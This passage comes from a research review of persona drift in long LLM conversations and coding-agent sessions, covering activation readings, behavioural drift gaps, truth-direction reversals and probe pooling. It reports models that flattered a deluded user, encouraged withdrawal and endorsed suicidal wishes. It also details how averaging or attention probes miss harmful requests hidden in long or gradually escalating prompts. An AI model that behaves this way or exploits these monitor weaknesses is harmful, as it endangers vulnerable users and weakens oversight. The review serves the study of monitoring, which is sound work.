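The case studies are closer to real drift. In them, a person or a language model played the user. Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages with capping on.

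In one conversation, the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its reading fell as the user kept pushing back. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen said the user was not losing touch with reality, and later called them a pioneer. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion.

In two other conversations, one with Qwen and one with Llama, a distressed user grew attached to the model and withdrew from other people. The readings fell slowly, and the models encouraged the withdrawal. Qwen missed a possible allusion to suicide, and Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

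These replays support the idea that the fall along the axis contributes to harm in longer conversations, but there are only a few of them, and Lu and colleagues chose them to illustrate failures. They also checked their capping setting against the case studies before choosing it, so the case studies aren't fully independent tests. The user's later messages were replies to the uncapped model. Lu and colleagues report that this didn't dramatically disrupt the conversations, but a real user might have responded differently to the capped model's more cautious answers.

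A low reading may be partly a result of out-of-character writing, as well as a warning of more to come. Lu and colleagues took readings at the middle layer but capped later ones, layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. In a transformer, information doesn't flow from later layers back to earlier ones, even between tokens, so capping the later layers can change a middle-layer reading only by changing the words the model writes, which the middle layer then processes. In the insider-trading conversation, capping removed the initial drop in the reading. At least in that case, the reading must have depended heavily on the text of the responses.

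### Real users and longer conversations

The drift curves come from three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. None was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering, since Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The users were simulated, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they probably don't behave entirely like real ones and recommend repeating the experiment with people.

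Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, came closest to this. They had 246 people chat with Llama 3.1 8B in two ten-minute sessions. At the last token of every user message, they took readings for six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, rather than using the Assistant Axis. They checked the trait vectors much as they had in *Neural Transparency*, and this time the requested level of the trait explained at least 90% of the variation in the readings for every trait, including sycophancy.

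Before the chats, the researchers measured how far a single message could move a reading. They simulated conversations of 12 messages in random order, with each message designed to bring out one end of a trait. With an ordinary assistant prompt, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy reading by an average of 0.66, on a scale from −1 to 1. A message designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy reading by only 0.06, while one designed to bring out honesty lowered that same reading by 0.23.

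This supports the view that the latest message can have a large effect on the reading, although the size of the effect depends on the trait. But the readings may miss the assistant that agrees with its user two hundred times. If even a message written to invite flattery barely raises the reading, ordinary agreement may not raise it at all. The effect could still build up over many turns, but the averages can't show this because Karny and colleagues randomized the order of the messages to cancel out the effects of position.

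The chats with real people included some large shifts. In one, the empathy reading dropped to −0.65 after the participant changed the subject to personal finance, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. The drop looks like a response to the new subject rather than a gradual loss of character. A monitor that compared only the start and end of the conversation would have reported substantial drift.

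In another chat, a participant asked for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. The participant found the model very kind and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although the reading was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat the readings as correct and the participant as mistaken. They again didn't check the vectors against independent judgements of the model's replies, so the reading might have been wrong instead. They also note that ten minutes is short compared with the companionship and emotional support conversations in which drift is most dangerous.

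*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) took readings along a direction that represents the user's role, from models playing the user in 100 conversations of 20–40 messages. The assistant's messages came from existing transcripts. The readings fell as the conversations went on, whether the simulated user had only a goal or also had a demographic profile, a writing style or both. Adding demographic details raised the average reading slightly, from −1.69 to −1.65, but made the decline steeper.

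This is independent evidence that readings for a role can fall during a conversation, though 40 messages are only about 20 exchanges. It also raises the concern that the simulated users in Lu and colleagues' experiment may have drifted too. If they became less like real users, they could have sent different messages late in a conversation, which would change the assistant's reading. Using three different simulators guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against a tendency they all share.

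*DelusionEval* (2026) draws on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots, with 12,591 turns in its test histories. It gives these histories to current models and checks their responses for behaviours associated with the spirals, such as those involving claims of sentience. The models still showed such behaviours. The test measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

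Someone could run an open model over such transcripts and record readings from its internals at every turn. Because another model wrote the responses, these readings would show how the open model represents the conversation, not how far it would have drifted itself. To measure its own drift, the open model would have to generate its own responses at many points in the transcript.

The flat curve for coding also covers only 15 turns of requests for help. It may not hold over longer agent sessions, since *ContextEcho* (2026) reports behavioural drift in coding-agent sessions that run for thousands of steps.

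## Do long agent runs drift further the longer they last?

*ContextEcho* reports that in real coding sessions thousands of steps long, models changed their manner within the first few dozen steps and then changed little. But the measurements concern the models' answers, not their activations, and most of them used only a limited stretch of each session, so they rule out slow, cumulative drift less firmly than the headline result suggests.

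### Three shapes of drift

Let x(t) be the amount of drift at step t, by whatever measure. One rule can produce three different curves:

x(t+1) = x(t) + c + k · (m − x(t)) + noise

Here c is a constant push away from the default, m is the level the drift moves towards, and k is the fraction of the remaining distance it covers at each step.

With k = 0 and c above zero, drift accumulates for as long as the run lasts. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents for scientific research, gives a common reason to expect this. As the context grows, the model's attention to early tokens weakens, and the agent increasingly keeps its output consistent with what it has already written instead of working to finish the task. Li and colleagues (2024) also attributed the drift they found within eight rounds to weakening attention, and their explanation gives no reason for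 drift to stop after eight rounds.

With c = 0 and k between 0 and 1, drift moves towards a stable level, m. If k is 0.1, it covers 90% of the distance in 22 steps and then fluctuates around m. If k is 1, it reaches m in one step, and earlier values have no further effect. In both cases, drift shifts early and then plateaus at a level that depends on the kind of text in the context rather than its length. An early shift would fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion that readings depend mostly on the latest user message.

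If drift accumulates, it should be greater late in a run than early. The other two curves both look flat late in a run, so telling them apart requires either frequent measurements at the start or a disturbance. If something pushes the model back to its default character and the drifted state is stable, the model should drift away again over the following steps.

### Questioning copies of a coding session

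Researchers at Accenture built *ContextEcho* to measure drift without disturbing the session. They take a recording of someone's real work with a coding agent and give a model a copy of the text up to some step. They tell the model to set the coding aside and ask it a brief question, such as what its favourite programming language is. Then they discard the copy so that the question can't affect later ones. A judge model scores the answer from 0, for a firm personal claim such as preferring Python, to 3, for a typical assistant's hedged answer, such as saying it has no preferences.

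A long context might change the answers whatever it contains, so the researchers also ask each question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The measure of drift is the difference:

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

The main score uses five questions about coding and the model's own nature. On one session, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real text, a gap of +0.83. On questions with factual answers, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested.

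That session had 9,643 steps, counting every message from the user and the agent. The researchers measured four Anthropic models at eight points in its first 1,500 steps, and separately at 12 points between step 100 and step 8,800.

| Model | Gap at step 1 | Step 25 | Step 1,000 | Average of the 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.68 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.04 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.72 |
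| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.24 | +0.80 | +1.08 | +0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.05 |

For all four models, the gap at step 25 is close to the average over the rest of the session. Sonnet 4.5 has a gap after one message, before anything could have accumulated. The higher values at step 1,000 may be noise, because the confidence intervals extend about 0.4 either way, and Sonnet 4.6 was back at +0.60 by step 1,500.

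The researchers then measured 57 sessions from 29 volunteers, 25 of them recorded with OpenAI's Codex CLI and the rest with Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions at ten evenly spaced points in each session, and before and after each compaction. The gap averaged +0.165. It was already present in the first tenth of the session and declined slightly, by 0.041, between the first third and the last. No single session showed a clear trend. The average gap varied much more between sessions, from −0.13 to +0.36, than between the start and end of a session.

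### What kind of text causes the shift

If drift built up from a run's particular history, changing that history should change the amount of drift. The researchers replaced the real text with a shuffled version and, in another test, with text from an unrelated session. The scores differed from the real text's by only 0.018 and 0.013 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The model apparently responds to being in the middle of agentic work, regardless of what the work is. This is evidence for an early shift rather than gradual accumulation.

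The size of the effect depends heavily on the reference. In these control tests, the gap was +0.200 compared with meaningless filler and +0.684 compared with an empty context. If both comparisons used the same answers to the real sessions, filler alone lowers the score by about 0.48 points, more than twice the 0.200 that the real content lowers it further. Much of the difference a user would notice between a fresh chat and a long session may therefore come from the length of the context rather than its content. The drift gap deliberately excludes this length effect, so it can't show whether the effect grows as sessions get longer.

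The flat curve also doesn't show whether a longer context shifts a model more, because in the main runs the model received a fixed window of text, not the whole session up to the cut. Questions at step 500 and step 5,000 therefore followed similar amounts of text. The first version of the benchmark mentions prefixes of about 30,000 characters, or perhaps 7,500 tokens. The comparison shows only that late stretches of a session don't shift a model more than early ones do. It could also miss novelty that is apparent only across the whole session.

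The researchers repeated the measurement with untruncated text to check this. The gap changed by only 0.01 between the start and end of the session, but the confidence interval runs from −0.17 to +0.18. The average gap is about 0.17, so the check can't rule out that drift doubles over a session, or that it disappears.

### What compaction changes

Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, so it might undo drift that came from the full text. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.019. The researchers had decided before the analysis to treat any average change within ±0.08 as no change. That margin is wide for a gap of 0.165, since removing almost half of the drift would still count as no change.

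The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem. In the 9,643-step session, the measurement after each compaction came 100 steps later, but Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had needed at most 25 steps to develop most of their gap at the start of that session. Even if compaction had reset them completely, they would have had time to drift again before the measurement. The result supports advising users not to rely on compaction to restore a model's original manner for long, but it doesn't establish that the summary itself carries the drift over.

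### Disagreement between judges and between models

The average gap for Sonnet 5 depends on which model judges the answers. Across five judges, it ranged from −0.116 with a GPT model to +0.166 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A negative gap means that answers after real sessions looked more like an assistant's than answers after filler did. Combining all five judges gave a gap of +0.037, about 1% of the scale, and combining only the Claude and GPT judges gave a gap indistinguishable from zero.

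A judge's constant bias cancels out when the same judge scores early and late answers, so the flat curve is more reliable than the average level. But if Sonnet 5 hardly drifts at all, we would expect a flat curve, and it tells us little about how drift develops in models that drift more. The four-model measurements on one session are more informative about those models.

Some models clearly drift more than others. Every judge family ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a later test on newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had +0.16 and GPT-6 Astra had +0.01. On the 9,643-step session, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations had gaps of at least 0.30 in absolute value. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning training predicted the size of its gap.

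Small samples caused some of the apparent disagreement. With five answers per condition, one judge gave Haiku 4.5 a gap of +0.80 and another gave it −0.20. With 125 answers per condition, they gave +0.90 and +0.82.

Some evidence doesn't depend on judges. One test called for a single shell command with no introduction, and a program measured the length of the response. Sonnet 4.6's median response was 6.8 times as long after the real session as after filler. The effect disappeared when the instruction specified the exact output, such as a one-word answer, and newer models often follow strict formats almost perfectly.

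The change in manner didn't make agents worse at continuing their work. Three models chose the details of the next tool call more accurately after the real session than after an unrelated one recorded with a GPT model, probably because the real session contained the file names and error messages they needed. Some of the lower scores may reflect sensible adaptation. A model that has spent hours on a Python project has reason to name Python when asked about languages, but the scale still counts that as drift.

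All of these models were continuing a recording. The researchers note that they haven't tested any of the 23 on a long session it generated itself. This matters particularly for the accumulation argument, which concerns agents trying to stay consistent with output they produced themselves.

### Divergence that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue for a stable state. They define drift at turn t as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over the next token:

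Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

Here qₜ comes from the model under test, and pₜ comes from a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the user's original goal along with the conversation so far. A value of zero means that the two models make identical predictions. The divergence then changes according to

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic change, ηₜ is bounded noise and δₜ is the effect of any reminder of the goal. An equilibrium D* is a level at which the expected change is zero.

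The researchers tested this on an eight-turn rewriting task, in which the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In a second test, models played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns. Divergence fluctuated in both tests but did not keep growing. To estimate the equilibrium divergence D* for the rewriting task, the researchers fitted a straight line, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ, where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. This gives D* = −a/b. A negative slope b means that high divergence tends to come down again, which they interpret as a restoring force.

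| Model | a | b | R² | D* | D* with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.5 | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

These fits don't require a restoring force. Suppose the divergence is just a constant m plus independent noise eₜ at each turn. Then

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = m − Dₜ + eₜ₊₁

This is a line with a slope of −1 and an intercept of m, and its R² would be one half in a long run. The values for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B match these almost exactly. A slope of −1 corresponds to k = 1 in the rule for the three shapes, so the data fit a level that the task sets immediately at least as well as they fit a gradual pull.

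Eight turns also give only seven turn-to-turn changes to fit, and some of the results look unstable. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this would make every deviation from the equilibrium 44% larger at the next turn and put it on the opposite side. Dongre and colleagues describe the effect of reminders as a consistent downward shift, but the fitted equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose. The customer simulations are better evidence for reminders, because average divergence fell by 6–12% in all three models tested.

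A slow trend would be invisible in runs this short. If Llama 3.1 70B's divergence rose by 0.1 per turn, it would rise by only 0.7 over the rewriting task, but the noise around its fitted line had a standard deviation of 4.3. At the same rate, it would rise by 100 over 1,000 turns. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) lists as an open question whether systems that run for thousands of turns stabilize or continue to degrade.

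Like the likelihood ratio between two models, the divergence could also miss the two hundred agreements, because both models adapt to them.

*ContextEcho* comes closer to testing for a stable drifted state, because it followed the effect of its reminders for longer. In ten sessions, it inserted a short exchange that told Sonnet 5 it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer briefly. The model's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 and stayed near the maximum for about 100 more messages. With a stable drifted state and k = 0.1, the score would have fallen most of the way back within 22 messages. However, the reminder stayed in the conversation and practically dictated the answers, so it may have hidden a pull back toward the drifted state. The effect of a reminder that only restated the session's goal faded.

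### Conversations between models

Stable states may be easier to find when no person or task directs the conversation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages, a pattern it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, which recounts this finding, looks for similar patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 topics. The study used a separate text encoder to convert each response into a vector, so its results describe the text, not the models' activations. It also subtracted each topic's average vector so that differences between topics, such as zoos and tuition fees, would not be mistaken for differences in the models' behavior.

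When a model debated a copy of itself, its final responses, or endpoints, tended to fall in a region typical of that model. The evidence that these regions are separate is weaker than it first appears. For each model, the researchers divided the average squared distance between its endpoints and the nearest rival's by the spread of its own endpoints. The ratios were between 1.5 and 4.1, and the researchers treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the ratio can never be below 1, even for two identical sets of points, because the average squared distance between two sets equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. A different test, of whether endpoints lie closer to those of the same model than to those of others, found weak but statistically significant clustering.

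If conversations converge on a stable state, those on different topics should become more alike. For three models the spread across topics shrank, in one case to 60% of its first-turn value. For the other five it grew by up to 2.6 times, so most of the models were not converging on a narrow set of states. Some behaviour also kept changing. Agreement with the previous speaker, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, and the conversations continued to move away from their opening topic.

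The most useful part of the study for measuring drift is its correction for ordinary variation. When two different models debated, each usually ended up between its own typical endpoint and its partner's. The researchers measured how far each model ended up from the line joining those two endpoints, as a fraction of the line's length. The average was 0.817. The same measurement gave 0.752 when they used the model's endpoints from debates with itself on other topics, where the partner could have had no influence. About 92% of the apparent movement was therefore ordinary variation between topics. The remaining 0.065 was statistically significant but small, and it was negative for two of the seven models. Activation distances over a long agent run need the same correction.

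### Do the activations follow the same curve?

*ContextEcho* includes one test of activations, on Qwen 3 32B. The researchers measured layer 32 activations along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues released for this model, both with about 3,000 tokens of a real session in the context and with an empty context. They then steered the model along the axis by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the difference between the two readings, to cancel the shift.

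As the steering got stronger, the reading recovered smoothly but the behavioural score fell by 0.24 points. The rank correlation between the two was −0.80. If that correlation covers only the four steering strengths, a value at least that far from zero would arise by chance a third of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that behaviour failed to recover than that steering made it worse.

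Several things could explain this. The change in manner may lie mostly in directions the Assistant Axis doesn't measure. The axis may represent helpfulness and professionalism more than the habit of denying preferences. Models in the 57 sessions still identified themselves as AIs, so what changed was narrower than their whole character. Steering a single layer may also be too weak, since Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The researchers didn't check whether the steered text stayed fluent, so poor writing could have affected the scores.

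The experiment moved the reading artificially and looked for a change in behaviour. Monitoring depends on whether the two change together in ordinary use, so the readings could still be useful for that. To test this, someone would have to take readings at many points in real sessions and compare them with the scores.

Repeating the 57-session measurement on Qwen 3 32B gave a gap of +0.469, positive in every session. The judge was a different model, so this can't be compared directly with Sonnet 5's +0.165. But it shows that the shift occurs in an open model, whose activations anyone can record. Running Qwen again on the same text and filler while recording activations would give an activation curve to compare with the behavioural one.

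The two curves may not match, because a score that can't go below 0 hides any further movement once it reaches 0, while a projection has no such limit. Existing results already disagree about Qwen. In Lu and colleagues' 15-turn coding conversations, both Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed within the assistant's usual range on the axis. In *ContextEcho*, Qwen's answers shifted, while Llama's gap was −0.03. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because three of the Anthropic models shifted within 25 steps, only about three user turns in that session. The difference could come from the tool calls and logs, which the shorter conversations lacked, or from a change in manner that the axis doesn't capture.

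Other researchers have taken readings at each step of a run. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) records an agent's activations at the last token it writes in each step, with everything so far in the context, and measures how similar they are across repeated runs of the same task. The tasks are questions that take a few searches to answer, so the runs are far shorter than a coding session. *REVEAL* (2026) has an open model process recorded runs of other agents and takes readings at fixed points in every cycle, such as the end of the agent's last response and the last token before its next one. Fixed points prevent the common error of comparing a reading from the middle of an error log with one from the middle of a sentence and mistaking the difference for drift.

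Even at fixed points, a single token's activation may be too noisy to measure drift. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared nearby runs of reasoning models and found that the distance between their single-token activations fluctuated strongly from one position to the next. It concludes that one token's activation mostly reflects the text immediately around it, and that the state of the whole run is spread across the context. A flat series of single-token readings over 5,000 steps could therefore mean that the model hasn't drifted, or that each reading captures too little of the run to show drift.

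## Does a direction in activation space keep its meaning late in a conversation?

Projections onto a direction can be compared across a trajectory only if the same value means the same thing at turn 1 and at turn 100. Developers usually fit a direction on short texts and apply it to long ones without checking that its meaning stays the same. At least one direction that separated true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation ranked false answers above true ones by the end.

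Let z be the actual strength of a trait at some turn and p the reading. Anyone who uses a fixed direction assumes that

p = a + b·z + noise

with the same a and b throughout the trajectory. If a changes, the readings move although the trait hasn't. If b shrinks, the readings become less sensitive, and if b turns negative, a higher reading means less of the trait. In the earlier three-turn example, the default assistant had a reading of 12 on the Assistant Axis and the average role-played character had 7. Suppose a long coding log lowers every reading by 3. An assistant that hasn't changed at all then has a reading of 9, which looks like three-fifths of the way to a role-played character.

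### Fitting a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption on Google's Gemma 3 27B, mainly with a direction for factuality. Factuality is convenient to test because the right answer to a factual question stays the same regardless of the conversation, whereas nobody has an independent measure of how sycophantic a model is at turn 50.

They had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. "Yes" was therefore correct as often as "No", so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token, once with "Yes" after the question and once with "No". They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict from these activations whether the answer was true. Its weights are the factuality direction,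 which gives a score φ(q, a) for a question q and an answer a. The score is higher for answers the regression classifies as true.

The margin score adds up how far the direction separates the two answers to each question:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A question with a score of 3 for the true answer and −2 for the false one contributes their difference, 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, because the false answer now scores higher along the direction. A constant added to both scores cancels out, so the margin depends on b but not on a.

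### Opposite day

In the first test, the researchers told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The separation weakened after the instruction and reversed after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as expected if it was following the instruction. A direction for ethics also reversed. Results for a second model, Qwen3 14B, were similar but noisier.

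The simplest explanation is that the direction tracked which answer the model treats as appropriate. In ordinary chats the appropriate answer is nearly always the true one, so the training questions couldn't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction on a training set that also included opposite-day versions of the questions, where the model is supposed to invert its answers. The new direction had to identify true answers in both versions, and they used it for all the conversations that followed.

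### Conversations that reverse the direction

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't produced. One was part of a published dialogue about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At several points, the researchers asked general science questions and questions tied to the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The margin stayed roughly the same for the general questions, but for the topic questions it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own accuracy changed similarly.

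| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the direction worked, starting about a third of the way through the model, so choosing another layer wouldn't have helped. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

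The readings changed even when Gemma was processing a recorded conversation it hadn't written. They changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, keeping as closely as possible to the original user's messages. This suggests that people studying drift can replay recorded conversations to find out when a direction fails.

The framing had a larger effect on the readings. They hardly changed after Gemma's context included a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, presented as a story the user had requested. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat, but much less than the conversations did. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

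The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether "Yes" was correct. With no conversation in the context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, the effect kept roughly the same sign throughout, so an intervention that works in one long context may fail in another.

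All this evidence comes from a handful of conversations that the researchers chose for being dramatic. The results show that a direction can reverse within one conversation, but not how often this happens in ordinary ones.

### Has the model changed, or did the direction never measure truth?

One interpretation is that the model now represents different claims as true. Its answers changed along with the readings, and the direction had already passed the opposite-day test, so it wasn't just predicting what the model would say. Lampinen and colleagues favour the weaker interpretation that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. The scripted argument supports their view, since a lasting change in knowledge wouldn't reverse with every message.

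The other interpretation is that the direction always measured something other than truth alone, perhaps what the current speaker believes. On opposite day, the speaker knows the real answers and states the opposite, so a direction for the speaker's beliefs would pass that test. In the chakras conversation, the speaker believes the claims, so the same direction would rank the answers wrongly even though its meaning hadn't changed. A storyteller doesn't believe the story, which would explain why the stories had so little effect. This account fits the main results about as well as the role-play account, and the two may be hard to tell apart.

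Evidence from short question-and-answer conversations suggests that a direction can predict truth without measuring it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged to the second answer, which the model gave after a follow-up from the user. If the probe measured truth, its score should have risen only when a wrong answer became right. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model sticks to an answer. The result held on new questions for this model and had some support in Llama 3 8B, but it failed on new questions for four other models. It is therefore a warning about what a probe may learn and doesn't describe probes in general.

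Instructions can also affect what a factuality direction picks up. *Representations in Motion* (2026) fitted separate factuality directions under honest system prompts and under 156 prompts that told the model to lie. The two directions agreed in early layers but pointed in opposite directions in later ones. The same happened with 100 prompts for sycophancy. Reading truth from early layers may not solve this problem, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. At layer 7 of the model it examined, a direction that depends on this polarity explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with 0.1 for one that doesn't.

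A lie detector built on the direction would misread the chakras conversation under either interpretation, but the remedies differ. If the direction measures the speaker's beliefs, a developer could add conversations in which the speaker sincerely believes false claims to the training set, and label the answers by the facts. If the resulting direction still separated true from false in new conversations of that kind, the model must represent the truth separately from the speaker's beliefs. Failure to find such a direction would be some evidence that the model doesn't keep the two apart.

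### Whether other directions fail too

This problem also affects concepts other than factuality. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect when a model lacks the information it needs, then tested the probes on 423 conversations in which the user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. In three of four models, the AUROC at the middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55. An AUROC of 0.20 means the probe mostly ranked the cases backwards, which corresponds to a negative b. The conversations averaged only about four turns, so a direction can fail long before turn 100.

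When Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on the conversations, the AUROC rose to about 0.93, so the information was still in the activations. It lay mostly along a different direction, 57° to 81° from the subspace spanned by the single-question directions. At 57°, a movement of 10 along the new direction changes a single-question reading by at most 5.4, and at 81° by at most 1.6.

Trait directions have done better in one test. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models by contrasting opposing system prompts, much as persona vectors are built. They then had the models rewrite replies in ten-turn conversations under instructions such as to answer in the happiest way possible, and removed the instruction from the context before taking readings on the new replies. Replies written under instructions to express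 a high level of the concept had higher readings in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

This is good evidence that b stayed positive for these traits within ten turns. It provides little evidence about a, because Martorell and Bianchi compared two replies at the same point in the same conversation, so anything the context added to both would cancel out. Instructions to be as happy as possible also produce much more obvious changes than drift is likely to.

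Neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis, and the evidence on it is indirect and mixed. When Lu and colleagues capped activations along the axis late in harmful conversations, the models behaved more like the default assistant, so the axis still had the expected effect. But in *ContextEcho*, steering restored the reading on Qwen 3 32B without restoring the model's manner. A more direct test would be to have a model write replies at turn 100, both as its default self and as several assigned characters, and check whether the readings were still near those from short conversations.

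### Short probes on long inputs

A detector can also fail on long inputs even if its direction keeps its meaning. A probe gives every token a score, and the detector has to combine these into a single score. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score 0. The average is 1.0 over 100 tokens and 0.001 over 100,000. A detector that averages the scores and uses a threshold of 0.5 catches the request in the short text but misses it in the long one.

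Kramár and colleagues measured this with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, most of them trained on short prompts. For the long tests, they inserted short requests into large collections of code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives the error rates for different kinds of pooling.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
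|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in short windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The moving average is half the current token's score plus half its own previous value, and the detector keeps the highest value the average reaches. Twenty tokens in a row scoring 5 bring the average almost exactly to 5, however long the text is. But one stray token scoring 12 is enough to bring it to 6, which explains why this method raises so many false alarms.

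An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. A token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its relevance score. If the 20 tokens of the request have relevance scores 5 higher than the rest, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The pooled score is then 4.9 over 100 tokens but only 0.14 over 100,000. Keeping half the total weight on the request in a million tokens would require a lead of 10.8, and training on short prompts does little to produce one that large. In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention probes raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed most of the attacks, although the paper describes the problem as too many false alarms.

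Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, just as it does with the number of turns. If each ordinary token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a text of a million tokens raises a false alarm 63% of the time. The probe in the table adds up several maxima, each found with a separate set of weights called a head. The method was also fragile in practice, as a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

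The best compromise among the probes trained only on short prompts averaged token scores within ten-token windows and kept the highest average. With equal weights, the request still scores 5, while a single stray token scoring 12 drops to 1.2. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the long prompts' activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

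These results suggest that the activations for a harmful request kept much the same meaning deep inside a long prompt, since changing the pooling recovered most of the missed attacks. That isn't surprising, because the surrounding code was unrelated to the request and gave the model no role to play. Lampinen and colleagues found a different problem that no choice of pooling can fix.

Kramár and colleagues came closer to testing drift with conversations that escalate gradually from innocent questions to attacks. On these, the windowed probe missed 26.3% of the attacks and the mean missed 63.3%. The moving average missed only 5.4%, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. The tests covered only users' inputs, so they don't show whether a probe could flag a problem partway through a model's own run.

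A monitor for drift needs different pooling from a monitor for attacks. A harmful request is a short passage in a long text, so an attack detector has to keep averaging from diluting it. The two hundred agreements are spread over the whole conversation, so averaging preserves them and taking the maximum misses them, as with the distance methods.

Lu and colleagues average Assistant Axis scores over each reply separately, so only tokens in the same reply can dilute a high score. That can still be a problem for coding agents. If a reply has 20 tokens of flattery that score 5 and 1,980 tokens of code that score 0, the average is 0.05. Leaving code blocks out of the average would help, but the monitor would then miss any effect of the model's character on the code.

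### Recalibrating for long conversations

One remedy is to fit the direction on more varied contexts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows why adding more examples of the same kind is not a substitute. He built directions for whether a model is being evaluated, varying only the wording that framed the prompts. Two directions built from different examples with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37.

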